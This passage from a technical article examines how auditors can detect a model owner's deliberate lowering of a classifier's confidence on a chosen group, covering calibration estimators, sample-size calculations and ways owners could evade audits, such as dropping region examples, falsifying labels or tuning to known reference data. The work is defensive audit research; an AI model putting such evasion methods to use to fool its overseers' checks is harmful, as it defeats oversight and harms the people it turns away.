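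In the 28-example bin, the correction reduces the average result to about 0. In the lender's bottom bin, it lowers the estimated gap only from 0.114 to 0.107. ECE uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* offers only a heuristic correction for absolute gaps.

Some improved estimators work better on an untampered model than on a tampered one. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* tested a "sweep" method, which uses as many bins as it can while accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Mirage violates that condition. The willows' bin has a confidence of about 0.19 and an accuracy of about 0.77, so it is likely to be more accurate than the bins just above it. The sweep would then use fewer, wider bins, which would mix the willows with more of the other inputs. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator with equally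 filled bins also had a much smaller bias than the sweep.

Instead of using bins, smooth ECE averages the errors of predictions with similar confidence, giving closer ones more weight. The width of this neighbourhood is set automatically. An owner can no longer hide a group by placing it across a bin edge, but a wide neighbourhood still dilutes the group's error, and opposite errors at the same confidence still cancel.

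*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* recommends sorting the predictions by confidence and plotting the running total of outcome minus confidence, which requires no bins or neighbourhoods. The plot is roughly level where the model is calibrated, rises where it is underconfident and falls where it is overconfident. For the lender's tampered model, the total would climb by 16 over the 140 predictions around 0.55 and then stay roughly level. The slope over that stretch is 16/140, or about 0.114, which matches the bin error, but the auditor does not have to choose the stretch in advance.

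Berta and colleagues remove the upward bias by testing each guess about miscalibration on new data. Their method, V-ECE, splits the reference dataset into five parts. On four of them, it learns how accuracy varies with confidence. It then predicts, for each example in the fifth part, whether accuracy at that confidence is higher or lower than the confidence. In the two-class case, the estimate is

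$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(c_i - \hat{p}_i),$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if the method expects underconfidence and −1 if it expects overconfidence, and $c_i - \hat{p}_i$ is the same difference that the regional gap averages. The method repeats this with each part in turn. If the model is calibrated, the differences average to 0 whatever signs the method chose. If it is miscalibrated, a wrong sign lowers the estimate, so on average V-ECE never exceeds the true error.

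The method only has to estimate the direction of the gap, not its exact size. For the lender's bottom bin, it would use about 112 predictions at a time and would nearly always get the direction right. It can also report underconfidence and overconfidence separately, which suits an auditor looking for lowered confidence.

To test V-ECE on models whose true calibration error was known, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of real classifiers, learned a realistic relationship between prediction and outcome from separate data, and drew new outcomes from that relationship. For two-class models, most estimators that learn and measure on the same data overestimated the error on 69% to 98% of the draws, while the versions of V-ECE overestimated it on 13% to 34%. The default version typically recovered 84% of the true error for two-class models and 72% for models with more than two classes.

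Ordinary ECE with 15 equally filled bins is simpler than the default V-ECE and was statistically tied with it on the two-class models. A version of V-ECE that fits a smooth curve with only a few parameters did slightly better than both. But none of the models in this benchmark had a deliberately tampered region. A smooth curve suits an ordinary model whose errors change gradually, but it could easily miss a sharp bump in error at one confidence level. The default V-ECE uses decision trees and should follow such a bump more closely, if the reference dataset contains enough of the tampered examples.

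A formal test instead checks whether a perfectly calibrated model could have produced an error this large by chance. T-Cal (Lee and colleagues, 2023) is one such test. Its guarantees assume that the true accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, according to Berta and colleagues. A narrow bump from Mirage may not fit that assumption. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a range of plausible values for a squared version of ECE, using an estimator with less bias than the T-Cal statistic.

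With thousands of examples, a formal test would also reject many untampered models, because it can detect miscalibration too small to matter. The untampered CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models would almost certainly fail. An auditor can avoid this by raising an alarm only when the whole range of plausible values for a bin error lies above the tolerance, alpha.

The tampered bins in the main experiments would meet that stricter condition. If the ordinary predictions were calibrated, the five errors would be between 4 and 29 standard errors above 0, given the bin sizes implied by the dilution. The tampered Credit model, which passed the ECE test at 0.03, has a bin error of 0.114 with a standard error of about 0.020. The range within two standard errors, 0.07 to 0.15, is entirely above an alpha of 0.05.

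## Whether the reference data cover the suspect region

The tampered Credit model fails the per-bin test because about 194 of the 9,000 people in the reference dataset are in the tampered region. If the auditor had instead collected 9,000 records from a lender that does not offer home improvement loans, none of those borrowers would be in the region, and the tampered model would look about as well calibrated as the original.

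Every calibration measure depends only on how the model behaves on the reference examples, so two models that behave identically on those examples get identical scores, whatever they do elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues proved a lemma that guarantees such pairs exist. If no reference example falls in the box the owner chose, the altered network gets the same score as the original on every calibration measure, and a better estimator would not help.

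The regional gap is undefined when the reference data contain no examples from the suspect region ($n_R = 0$), so the lack of coverage is at least visible. ECE still produces an ordinary-looking number in that case.

### Removing the region from the reference data

Rabanser and colleagues tested how much coverage matters by removing a fraction $\rho$ (rho) of the tampered region's examples from the reference data. If $p$ is the original distribution, $R$ the region and $\bar{R}$ everything outside it, the shifted distribution gives any set of inputs $A$ the probability

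$$p_\rho(A) = \frac{p(A \cap \bar{R}) + (1-\rho)\,p(A \cap R)}{p(\bar{R}) + (1-\rho)\,p(R)}.$$

The numerator keeps everything outside the region and a fraction $1-\rho$ of what is inside. The denominator rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. On Credit, the region's share falls from 2.16% at $\rho = 0$ to 1.09% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.22% at $\rho = 0.9$.

On every dataset, detection weakened as $\rho$ approached 1. The published results are reliability diagrams without a table of values, but the main experiments allow an estimate of the bin error. If tampered predictions make up a share $s$ of their bin before the removal, they make up $(1-\rho)s/(1-\rho s)$ afterwards. Multiplying that share by the regional gap gives the bin error, provided the ordinary predictions in the bin are calibrated.

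| Data | Region examples left at ρ = 0, 0.5, 0.9 | Estimated bin error at ρ = 0, 0.5, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 22, 11, 2 | 0.37, 0.28, 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100, 50, 10 | 0.58, 0.49, 0.21 |
| UTKFace | 1,087, 543, 109 | 0.33, 0.28, 0.13 |
| Credit | 194, 97, 19 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.02 |
| Adult | 820, 410, 82 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.01 |

Removing half the willows hardly lowers the bin error, because few other images share their bin. The two-class models lose their signal faster. With an alpha of 0.05, all five would still fail at $\rho = 0.5$, but Credit and Adult would pass at $\rho = 0.9$. The estimate for the Gaussian mixture at $\rho = 0.9$ depends on two data points, so chance could easily change it.

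Even at $\rho = 1$, the models remained slightly underconfident, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the smoothness of neural networks. An auditor cannot count on underconfidence spilling over from the region to nearby points, because the altered network in the lemma has no such spillover. An owner who used Mirage could also train on extra examples from just outside the region to restore the confidence there. Slight underconfidence is common in models that nobody has tampered with, such as several of the transformers that Ao and colleagues measured, and the auditor could not tell from it which group the owner had picked or how large the gap inside the region was.

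### How many examples are enough

A few examples from the suspect region may not be enough either. Suppose the auditor has $n$ labelled examples from it, and the model's confidence on them is about $c$. If the model is calibrated there, its accuracy on the sample varies around $c$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$. Because the auditor is looking only for underconfidence, they can use a one-sided test that raises an alarm when accuracy is more than 1.645 standard deviations above $c$. A calibrated model would trigger this alarm about 5% of the time.

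If the owner has tampered with the region, accuracy varies around a higher value $a$ instead. For a 90% chance of an alarm, $a$ must lie 1.282 of its own standard deviations above the alarm level:

$$a - 1.282\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = c + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{c(1-c)} + 1.282\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{a-c}\right)^2.$$

In the Adult region at an epsilon of 0.10, Mirage's target confidence is 0.55 and the accuracy is 0.7625, so

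$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.497 + 1.282 \times 0.426}{0.2125}\right)^2 \approx 41.2.$$

The auditor therefore needs 42 examples from the region. The region holds 8.39% of the data, so a random reference dataset would need about 500 examples (42/0.0839) to contain that many. The same calculation for Credit gives very different answers at two values of epsilon.

| Region and epsilon | Target confidence | Accuracy | Region examples needed | Random reference examples needed | Region examples in the actual dataset |
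|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.763 | 42 | about 500 | 820 of 9,769 |
| Credit, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.937 | 11 | about 500 | 194 of 9,000 |
| Credit, 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.939 | 426 | about 20,000 | 194 of 9,000 |

Adult and Credit need about the same total in the first two rows because Credit's larger gap makes up for its smaller region. At an epsilon of 0.80 the gap is only 0.039. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so the 194 examples in the actual dataset would reveal the tampering only about 58% of the time. This weak tampering would matter only if the lender's threshold were around 0.90 or higher.

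These numbers are approximate because the formula uses the normal curve, which is rough for small samples. An exact calculation raises the 11 for Credit to 14. For the willows, where the gap is 0.73, four photographs would be enough. A random set of 500 people contains 42 from the Adult region on average, so about half of such sets would contain fewer. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 42, the auditor would need a set of about 640.

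The calculation also assumes that the model reaches Mirage's target confidence, that it was calibrated on the region beforehand, and that the auditor chose the region before seeing the results.

### Building the reference set

Most people in a random sample fall outside the suspect region. An auditor who can select people by their recorded attributes could draw 426 applicants directly from the Credit region instead of collecting nearly 20,000 at random. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recommend such stratified sampling for fairness audits because small groups limit what an audit can detect. Smaller reference sets also make Confidential Guardian faster, because its cryptographic proof takes time for every example.

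Oversampling distorts the pooled measures. In the running example, 40 of the 1,000 applicants were in the tampered region, and they produced an error of 0.114 in the bottom bin and an ECE of 0.016. If the auditor drew 500 applicants from that region and 500 from everybody else, the bin error would be about 0.36 and the ECE would be 0.20. Neither figure is accurate for the lender's actual applicants, only 4% of whom belong to the region.

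To recover the population figures, the auditor can weight each example by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. People from the region would get a weight of 0.04/0.50 = 0.08, and everyone else would get 0.96/0.50 = 1.92. The weighted bin error is again 0.114 and the weighted ECE 0.016. Weighting reduces precision, so the weighted ECE is about as noisy as one from 540 randomly sampled applicants.

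The auditor should report the region's own gap separately, without these weights. The extra examples make this estimate more precise. With 500 people from the region instead of 40, the standard error of the model's accuracy on them falls from 0.034 to 0.010. But oversampling also magnifies the effect of any error in the group that tampering did not cause, so a tolerance that suits a random sample would not suit the oversampled bins.

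An auditor can safely choose people for the reference data by their attributes, but not by how their loans turned out. A sample with too many defaults would make the model look wrong too often, even if its confidence was justified.

The Credit data record repayment only for loans that a lender issued. If a lender's tampering discourages applicants in the suspect region, few of them will get loans, and the auditor will have few outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. Records from before the tampering or from other lenders could fill the gap, but those borrowers may differ from the people the lender turned away.

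Errors in the labels can hide tampering too. If a fraction $e$ of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, the model's measured accuracy falls from $a$ to $a - e(2a-1)$. With 10% of the labels wrong, the gap in the Credit region at an epsilon of 0.20 would shrink from 0.34 to 0.25, which is still easy to detect. At an epsilon of 0.80, having about 4.4% of the labels wrong would remove the gap.

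Finally, the examples have to resemble the inputs the model receives in use. A region may depend on one field of the application form. If the auditor's records leave the purpose of the loan blank, the model treats a borrower who wanted a home improvement loan as outside the region, and the confidence keeps its original value. Economic conditions can also change the gap between accuracy and confidence. If unexpected defaults cut accuracy in the region from 0.94 to 0.84, the gap would shrink by 0.10 even though the tampering was the same. Rabanser and colleagues advise auditors to test calibration on several reference datasets covering different periods and subpopulations.

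### Combinations of attributes

A dataset can include many people with each attribute and still have very few in a region that combines several. It might have thousands of borrowers under 35, thousands with credit scores below 600 and thousands with home improvement loans, but hardly any who fit all three.

Subgroups get small quickly as attributes are combined. If each attribute splits the borrowers in half independently of the others, a reference dataset of 9,000 has about 1,125 people for each combination of three attributes, 141 for six and nine for ten. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) describes these small subgroups as the main obstacle to checking calibration in all subgroups.

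Medical researchers face the same limit. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) considers it practically unachievable to calibrate a model for every combination of its predictors. It suggests separate calibration plots for groups chosen in advance, such as patients grouped by menopausal status. An auditor can do the same for the groups that a lender has the strongest motive to turn away. This covers the likely targets, but an owner who knows which groups will be checked can target a different combination of predictors.

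### Regions that no one has named

Feng and colleagues developed a test for whether any subgroup is badly calibrated, which the auditor can run without naming a subgroup. They designed it for models that predict the risk of an event, such as death within a year. An auditor could apply it to a classifier by treating a correct prediction as the event and the classifier's confidence as the predicted probability of that event.

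In the simplest version, the auditor splits the reference data in two and trains a model on one part to predict each residual, $c_i - \hat{p}_i$, from the inputs. Call its prediction $\hat{g}(x_i)$. The auditor then sorts the other part from the largest predicted residual to the smallest and keeps a running total. The test statistic is the highest value the total reaches:

$$T = \max_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i:\, \hat{g}(x_i) \ge \gamma} \bigl(c_i - \hat{p}_i - \delta\bigr)\,\hat{g}(x_i)$$

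Here $\delta$ is the underconfidence the auditor tolerates, with $\hat{p}_i + \delta$ capped at 1, and $\gamma$ is the cut-off at which the total stops. If the predicted residuals have picked out an underconfident group, the total rises across that group and then levels off or falls. The position of the peak roughly indicates the group's size.

The auditor simulates new outcomes in which each prediction is right with probability $\hat{p}_i + \delta$, and recomputes $T$ many times to see how high it can get by chance. If the real $T$ is above 95% of the simulated values, the auditor raises an alarm. Feng and colleagues prove that this limits false alarms to 5% for any sample size when the data are split once. A cross-validated version uses the data more efficiently, but has the same guarantee only in the limit of large samples.

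One trial of the test used a model that predicted one-year mortality for patients of a San Francisco hospital. The model was trained on 250,000 patients, and the audit sets had 4,000 to 8,000. With a tolerance of 0.025, the test's detection rate for underestimated risk reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. The affected group was defined by a combination of two attributes, age under 60 and predicted risk above 40%.

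These audit sets are small for such a broad search. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which applies the test to skin-cancer models, notes that competing methods typically need at least tens of thousands of examples. Those methods aim for guarantees over a whole list of groups, whereas Feng and colleagues test only whether some badly calibrated group exists.

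Their results don't establish that the test would find a region as small as the one in Credit. In their simulations, the badly calibrated groups made up at least 25% of the data, and nobody had tampered with the mortality model. The test doesn't require anyone to name the suspect region, but it can only find subgroups that appear in the audit data.

### False alarms from many groups

An auditor who tests many named groups must allow for false alarms. If 100 groups are all calibrated and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about five will look tampered with by chance. The chance of at least one false alarm is above 99% if the tests are independent. For the 9,120 groups in the earlier example, the auditor should expect 456 false alarms.

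The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 9,120 groups, the alarm level rises from 1.645 standard deviations to about 4.4. The sample-size formula then requires 166 people for the Adult region and 54 for Credit at an epsilon of 0.20. The datasets have 820 and 194 people in these regions, so both regions would still stand out. Credit at an epsilon of 0.80 would need about 1,760 people from the region, or more than 80,000 random reference examples.

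The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their errors tend to occur together. The simulations of Feng and colleagues avoid this by comparing the largest real result with the largest simulated one. An auditor can use the same comparison with several models that predict the residuals, though each added model makes the alarm level somewhat stricter.

The auditor could also search one half of the reference data for suspicious groups and test only the most suspicious one on the other half. That test needs no correction for the number of groups searched. On Credit, the second half would hold about 97 people from the tampered region, far more than the 14 that a single test needs at an epsilon of 0.20. The search may not find the region's exact boundaries. If only half of the flagged group belonged to the region, the gap would be about half as large and the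 test would need three to four times as many people, but the second half would still have enough. An auditor with a larger budget could also collect new examples from the flagged group alone.

### Who supplies the data, and when

Confidential Guardian normally takes its reference dataset from the auditor, but Rabanser and colleagues note that the owner can supply a hidden one instead. This is cheaper because the owner already has suitable data, but the auditor has to trust that the data are representative. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this option for less adversarial settings, such as quality assurance in medicine or government.

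A dishonest lender could easily abuse that trust because it knows exactly who is in the tampered region. It could set $\rho$ to 1 by leaving out 194 of the 9,000 people. Or it could keep them and falsify 65 labels in the region so that correct predictions count as wrong, which would close the gap of 0.34 while changing less than 1% of the labels in the dataset. If the data stay hidden, the auditor has little chance of noticing either change.

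An auditor's own dataset is safer, provided the owner has not seen it in advance. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, by Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), considers an auditor who checks a company's answers in two ways. The auditor tests them for demographic parity, meaning that two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, and compares them with independent knowledge of the task, such as a labelled dataset. If the company knows what the auditor will compare its answers with, and at least one model would pass both checks, the company can always pass by giving that model's answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that auditors should not rely on public datasets.

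The same problem arises with calibration. A lender who knows the reference examples could restore the model's confidence on those examples and leave it low for everyone else in the region. The altered model would then pass the check even though the reference data covered the region. The lemma's construction provides a way to do this, because it can change confidence in a tiny box around each known example as well as in one large box.

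The auditor can prevent this by revealing the examples only after the owner has committed to a fixed model. The published algorithm for Confidential Guardian lists the reference dataset as a public input and begins with the owner committing to the model. It does not require the owner to commit before seeing the data, so the auditor has to insist on that order. After the audit, the owner knows the examples and could tune the next version of the model to them, so the next audit needs new examples. This adds to the cost that Rabanser and colleagues associate with data the owner has not seen.

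Companies have responded to known test queries. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators' search results improved, but Meta avoided the cost of verifying advertisers systematically.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's examples in a larger candidate set. The owner first commits to the model's answers for every candidate. The auditor then retrieves only the answers to its own examples through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which records a user looks up. The owner can't tailor the answers to the auditor's examples because it doesn't know which candidates they are.

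The method was developed for demographic parity. In an ordinary audit with 400 examples split evenly between two groups, a company can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers. It needs even fewer changes if one group is smaller. On credit-card records, hiding half the gender disparity took 38 changes in an ordinary audit and 152 with the hidden set. The auditor also had 50 verification examples whose true answers it knew, and the chance of catching a changed answer among them rose from 20% to 36%.

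That improvement depends on how certain the company wants to be of passing. The 152 changes remove the whole disparity, which is far more than the limit requires. About 75 changes among the 13,500 candidates would bring the disparity exactly to the limit, and a random audit set would then pass about half the time. The company would then have changed the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit, so the verification examples would be no more likely to expose the tampering.

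Godinot and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other measures, though they have not tested it on calibration. They also warn that hiding the audit set is not always enough. The model's owner, like the auditor, knows the candidate set and can still alter answers across all of it. If the candidate set contains no one from the tampered region, the audit set that the auditor secretly draws from it won't include anyone from there either.

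## What a failed or a passed check proves

Suppose the reference data cover the self-employed applicants well and the lender's model fails the check. The auditor then knows that the model's confidence does not match its accuracy, but not why. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that miscalibration can be unintentional, and say that a failed audit does not prove tampering on its own but calls for further investigation.

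### Miscalibration that nobody intended

Ordinary training choices can make a model underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones and found that the recent ones were more accurate but systematically underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the recent models, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038.

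Label smoothing, a common training technique, resembles Mirage. It lowers the target for the true class from 100% to, say, 90% and divides the rest equally among all the classes, which is the same formula as Mirage's target with an epsilon of 0.90. Engineers apply it lightly to every input to help a model generalise, whereas Mirage applies a much stronger version to one region.

Language models usually err in the other direction. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions in a chat.

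| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned accuracy | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 0.066 | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 0.057 | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 0.043 | 73.0% | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 0.040 | 83.2% | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 0.062 | 58.1% | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.5% | 0.245 |

Tuning improved accuracy but worsened calibration in all six. ECE rose by 0.158 on average, mostly because of the tuning itself and partly because of the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE covers the probabilities of all four answer options, not just the chosen one, but the value for the smaller Gemma model doesn't fit that description well. If that model put all its probability on one option each time, its ECE would be 0.42 for the chosen answers alone but only 0.21 across all four options.

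*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes models' confident guessing to incentives in training. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for benchmark accuracy end up rewarding confident guesses.

An untampered language model can also produce the pattern that Mirage leaves. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times and measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but the same models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but often far fewer than 50 responses gave it. If 30 responses give it, the confidence is 0.60, well below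 the model's accuracy.

Calibration can also deteriorate after deployment, though the change may be small. According to *Beyond P-Values* (2026), causes in medicine include changes in patient populations, disease prevalence, measurement practices and clinical workflows. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a cardiovascular risk model gradually began to overestimate risk, in line with a falling rate of disease in Britain. An auditor who measures confidence in the predicted class would see this as underconfidence. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% gets the prediction "no disease" with 90% confidence, but if the true risk has dropped to 8%, such predictions are right 92% of the time.

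A sudden change of population damages calibration far more. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) recalibrated five kidney-disease models until their ECE was near zero on their own data. On patients from another source, every model's calibration error rose by more than 0.67. The second dataset was a demonstration set of 100 patients with some measurements missing, intended as a stress test, so the result illustrates the problem but does not estimate its usual size. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured an ECE of 0.349 for WildGuard, a model that screens requests for harmful content, on prompts written to evade such filters. WildGuard still classified those prompts well, with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, of 92.8%.

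Rabanser and colleagues expect some miscalibration to remain after temperature scaling, especially where data are sparse or classes are rare. So even a model that nobody has tampered with is likely to be miscalibrated on a minority that a lender might want to turn away. Large regions can also have their own errors, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in the language models they studied.

### How many of the flagged models are honest

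Since honest models can fail, the meaning of a failure depends on how common tampering is. Let $\pi$ be the share of models that somebody has tampered with, $s$ the chance that a tampered model fails the check and $f$ the chance that an honest one fails. Bayes' rule gives the share of honest models among those that fail:

$$P(\text{honest} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi s}$$

Nobody has measured $\pi$, so the rates in the next table are hypothetical. In this example, an auditor checks 1,000 models, and 90% of tampered models and 20% of honest ones fail the check. The last column shows the result if only 5% of honest models fail.

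| Share tampered with | Tampered models that fail | Honest models that fail | Honest share of failures | Honest share if 5% of honest models fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 198 | 96% | 85% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% | 5% |

If tampering is rare, most of the models that fail have not been tampered with, even with the better check. The first row probably applies to a regulator who checks every lender. A regulator who checks a single lender after many complaints from self-employed applicants may be closer to the last row, and can be more confident that a model that fails was tampered with.

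A poorly chosen tolerance can make a failed check uninformative. At an ECE tolerance of 0.03, three of the five untampered models and three of the five tampered models in the main experiments fail. If those rates held generally, $s$ and $f$ would be equal, and the share of untampered models would be the same among failures as among all models.

More evidence can greatly change the share of failing models that are honest. In the second row, 90 tampered and 180 honest models fail, so the honest share is 67%. Suppose 95% of the tampered models but only 30% of the honest ones are underconfident at the point of failure. Keeping only the underconfident failures leaves about 86 tampered and 54 honest models, which lowers the honest share to 39%. If 80% of those tampered models and 10% of those honest ones also have a sharp spike at one confidence level, keeping only the models with a spike lowers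 the honest share to about 7%.

### Telling tampering from its innocent causes

Under the published Confidential Guardian protocol, the auditor learns only whether every bin passed, not which bin failed or in which direction. To investigate further, the auditor needs either the lender's totals for each bin or permission to query the model directly.

The easiest evidence to check is whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Mirage lowers confidence, so an auditor can largely rule it out as the cause of an overconfident bin. This would largely rule out Mirage for most failures among instruction-tuned language models, which tend to be overconfident, but not for an image classifier like ConvNeXt, which tends to be underconfident.

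Temperature scaling can help distinguish a general calibration error from a local one. Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, which suggests that the model was underconfident across its predictions. A single temperature cannot repair one tampered region, so an error that remains after scaling points to a local cause. That cause is not necessarily tampering, since the untampered CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models also had errors that remained.

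A spike at one confidence level is suspicious only if the predictions in it are right more often than their confidence implies. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a spike in a model with no sign of tampering. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images, gave all 2,000 of its answers on one benchmark a confidence of about 0.999, but only 55.6% were right. Those answers were overconfident, so Mirage could not have caused the spike.

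The auditor can also look for the edge of the region. In the Credit experiment, the region ended at age 35 and at a credit score of 600. An auditor could submit the same application twice and change only the age, from 34 to 36. If confidence jumped from 0.60 to 0.90, the auditor would know that the model treats the two ages very differently, without needing to know whether anyone repaid. A jump that follows a protected attribute such as age also suggests a motive. However, some models that nobody has tampered with also have sharp cut-offs, especially those built from decision trees. The recorded attributes might also show no clear edge if the owner defined the region by a proxy such as postcode, or by examples, as with the willows.

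To separate tampering from drift, the auditor can run the old and new versions of the model on the same current data. If both are underconfident about the self-employed, the applicants or the economy have probably changed. If only the new version is underconfident, something changed in the model, and the lender should be able to explain what. The auditor can also check when the miscalibration began. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a control chart that accumulates evidence of miscalibration as outcomes arrive and signals when the total crosses a limit. Drift would usually build up gradually, while tampering would begin with the release of a new version. An ordinary retraining could also cause a sudden change, so the auditor can use the date to identify which release to examine but not to establish who was at fault.

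If no earlier version exists, the auditor can train a separate model on similar data. If that model is also underconfident about the same applicants, the cause probably lies in the data or the method. One comparison may not be enough, since Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that regional errors vary between model families and sizes. Several models of the same type as the lender's would give a better idea of the normal range.

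Training records come closest to direct proof. Mirage needs a rule or list that marks the region and a separate training objective for inputs in it, and an honest lender has little reason to have either. A lender could leave fewer traces by tampering with the data instead. Rabanser and colleagues mention that flipping labels or adding noise to features can have a similar effect, although these methods are harder to tune and may reduce accuracy. The training code would then look ordinary, so the auditor would have to compare the training data with the original records.

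The auditor does not always need to establish intent. A model that is right about 90% of self-employed applicants but sends them all to manual review harms them whatever the cause. The auditor can require the lender to correct the model's confidence and then repeat the check on new examples.

### Passing when accuracy falls too

A pass seems more conclusive than a failure. With the rates from the second row of the table, 730 of the 1,000 models pass, and only 10 of those (1.4%) have been tampered with. But this assumes that the check detects 90% of tampered models, and some kinds of tampering leave no gap between confidence and accuracy for it to detect.

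One such kind is Mirage with epsilon set to 0, which lowers accuracy in the region along with confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found this on all five datasets.

| Data | Region accuracy before, after | Target confidence | Overall accuracy before, after | ECE before, after | Bin error at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 100%, 33.79% | 33.3% | 97.62%, 94.17% | 0.0327, 0.0399 | 0.0335 |
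| CIFAR-100 | 91.98%, 6.11% | 5.0% | 83.98%, 82.43% | 0.0662, 0.0702 | 0.0691 |
| UTKFace | 61.68%, 9.14% | 8.3% | 56.91%, 42.28% | 0.0671, 0.0813 | 0.0667 |
| Credit | 93.61%, 51.34% | 50.0% | 91.71%, 90.96% | 0.0094, 0.0138 | 0.0254 |
| Adult | 76.32%, 50.84% | 50.0% | 85.02%, 78.13% | 0.0109, 0.0155 | 0.0242 |

On CIFAR-100, the share of willows that the model recognised as trees fell from 92% to 6%, barely better than random guessing among 20 classes, yet ECE rose only from 0.0662 to 0.0702. The milder attack in the main experiment, which kept the predictions intact, had raised ECE to 0.1821. With alpha set to 0.08, the check would catch all five models in the main experiments but pass the targeted bin on all five datasets here.

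The check misses this because calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not whether that accuracy has dropped or could be higher. In each region, accuracy after the attack is within about 1.3 percentage points of the target confidence, so the damaged model is almost perfectly calibrated there.

Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by only 1.6 points, so an auditor needs accuracy by region to see the damage reliably, as with Credit. On Adult, overall accuracy fell by 6.9 points. The region can account for only about 2.1 of those points, so the attack must also have damaged predictions outside it.

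### Real uncertainty that the owner could have avoided

A lender can make a model uncertain about one group without using Mirage, by collecting little information about the group or leaving out information it already has.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. A malicious official uses prior arrests and other details to sort black defendants into groups with a risk of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores those details for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups. If the official detains everyone above 30%, the black defendants in the 40% group stay in jail and every white defendant goes free. The paper compares this with redlining, in which a lender ignores information about the group it wants to exclude, and says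 there was no evidence that organisations had deliberately built risk scores this way.

With abstention, the same method can turn away a whole group. Suppose 65 of 100 self-employed applicants would repay. The lender stops asking for their business accounts, so the model can't tell which of them would repay and predicts repayment for everyone at a confidence of 0.65. The regional gap is 0, as in the earlier example of errors that cancel within a group, but all 100 applicants fall below the abstention threshold of 0.75.

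*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that nobody can identify this kind of manipulation from the scores and outcomes alone. An auditor who obtained the missing accounts could find it:

| Business accounts | Applicants | Would repay | Accuracy of the model | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 60 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.65 | +0.30 |
| Weak | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.45 |
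| All | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

A model that used the accounts could predict repayment for the first row and default for the second, and would be right 57 + 32 = 89 times out of 100. The accounts show both the miscalibration and the accuracy the lender gave up.

A lender who trained the model on very few self-employed borrowers is harder to catch. The model's mistakes may not be linked to any missing field, so the auditor may have no attribute to split the group by. The best test is to train another model on more data about the group and see whether it does better.

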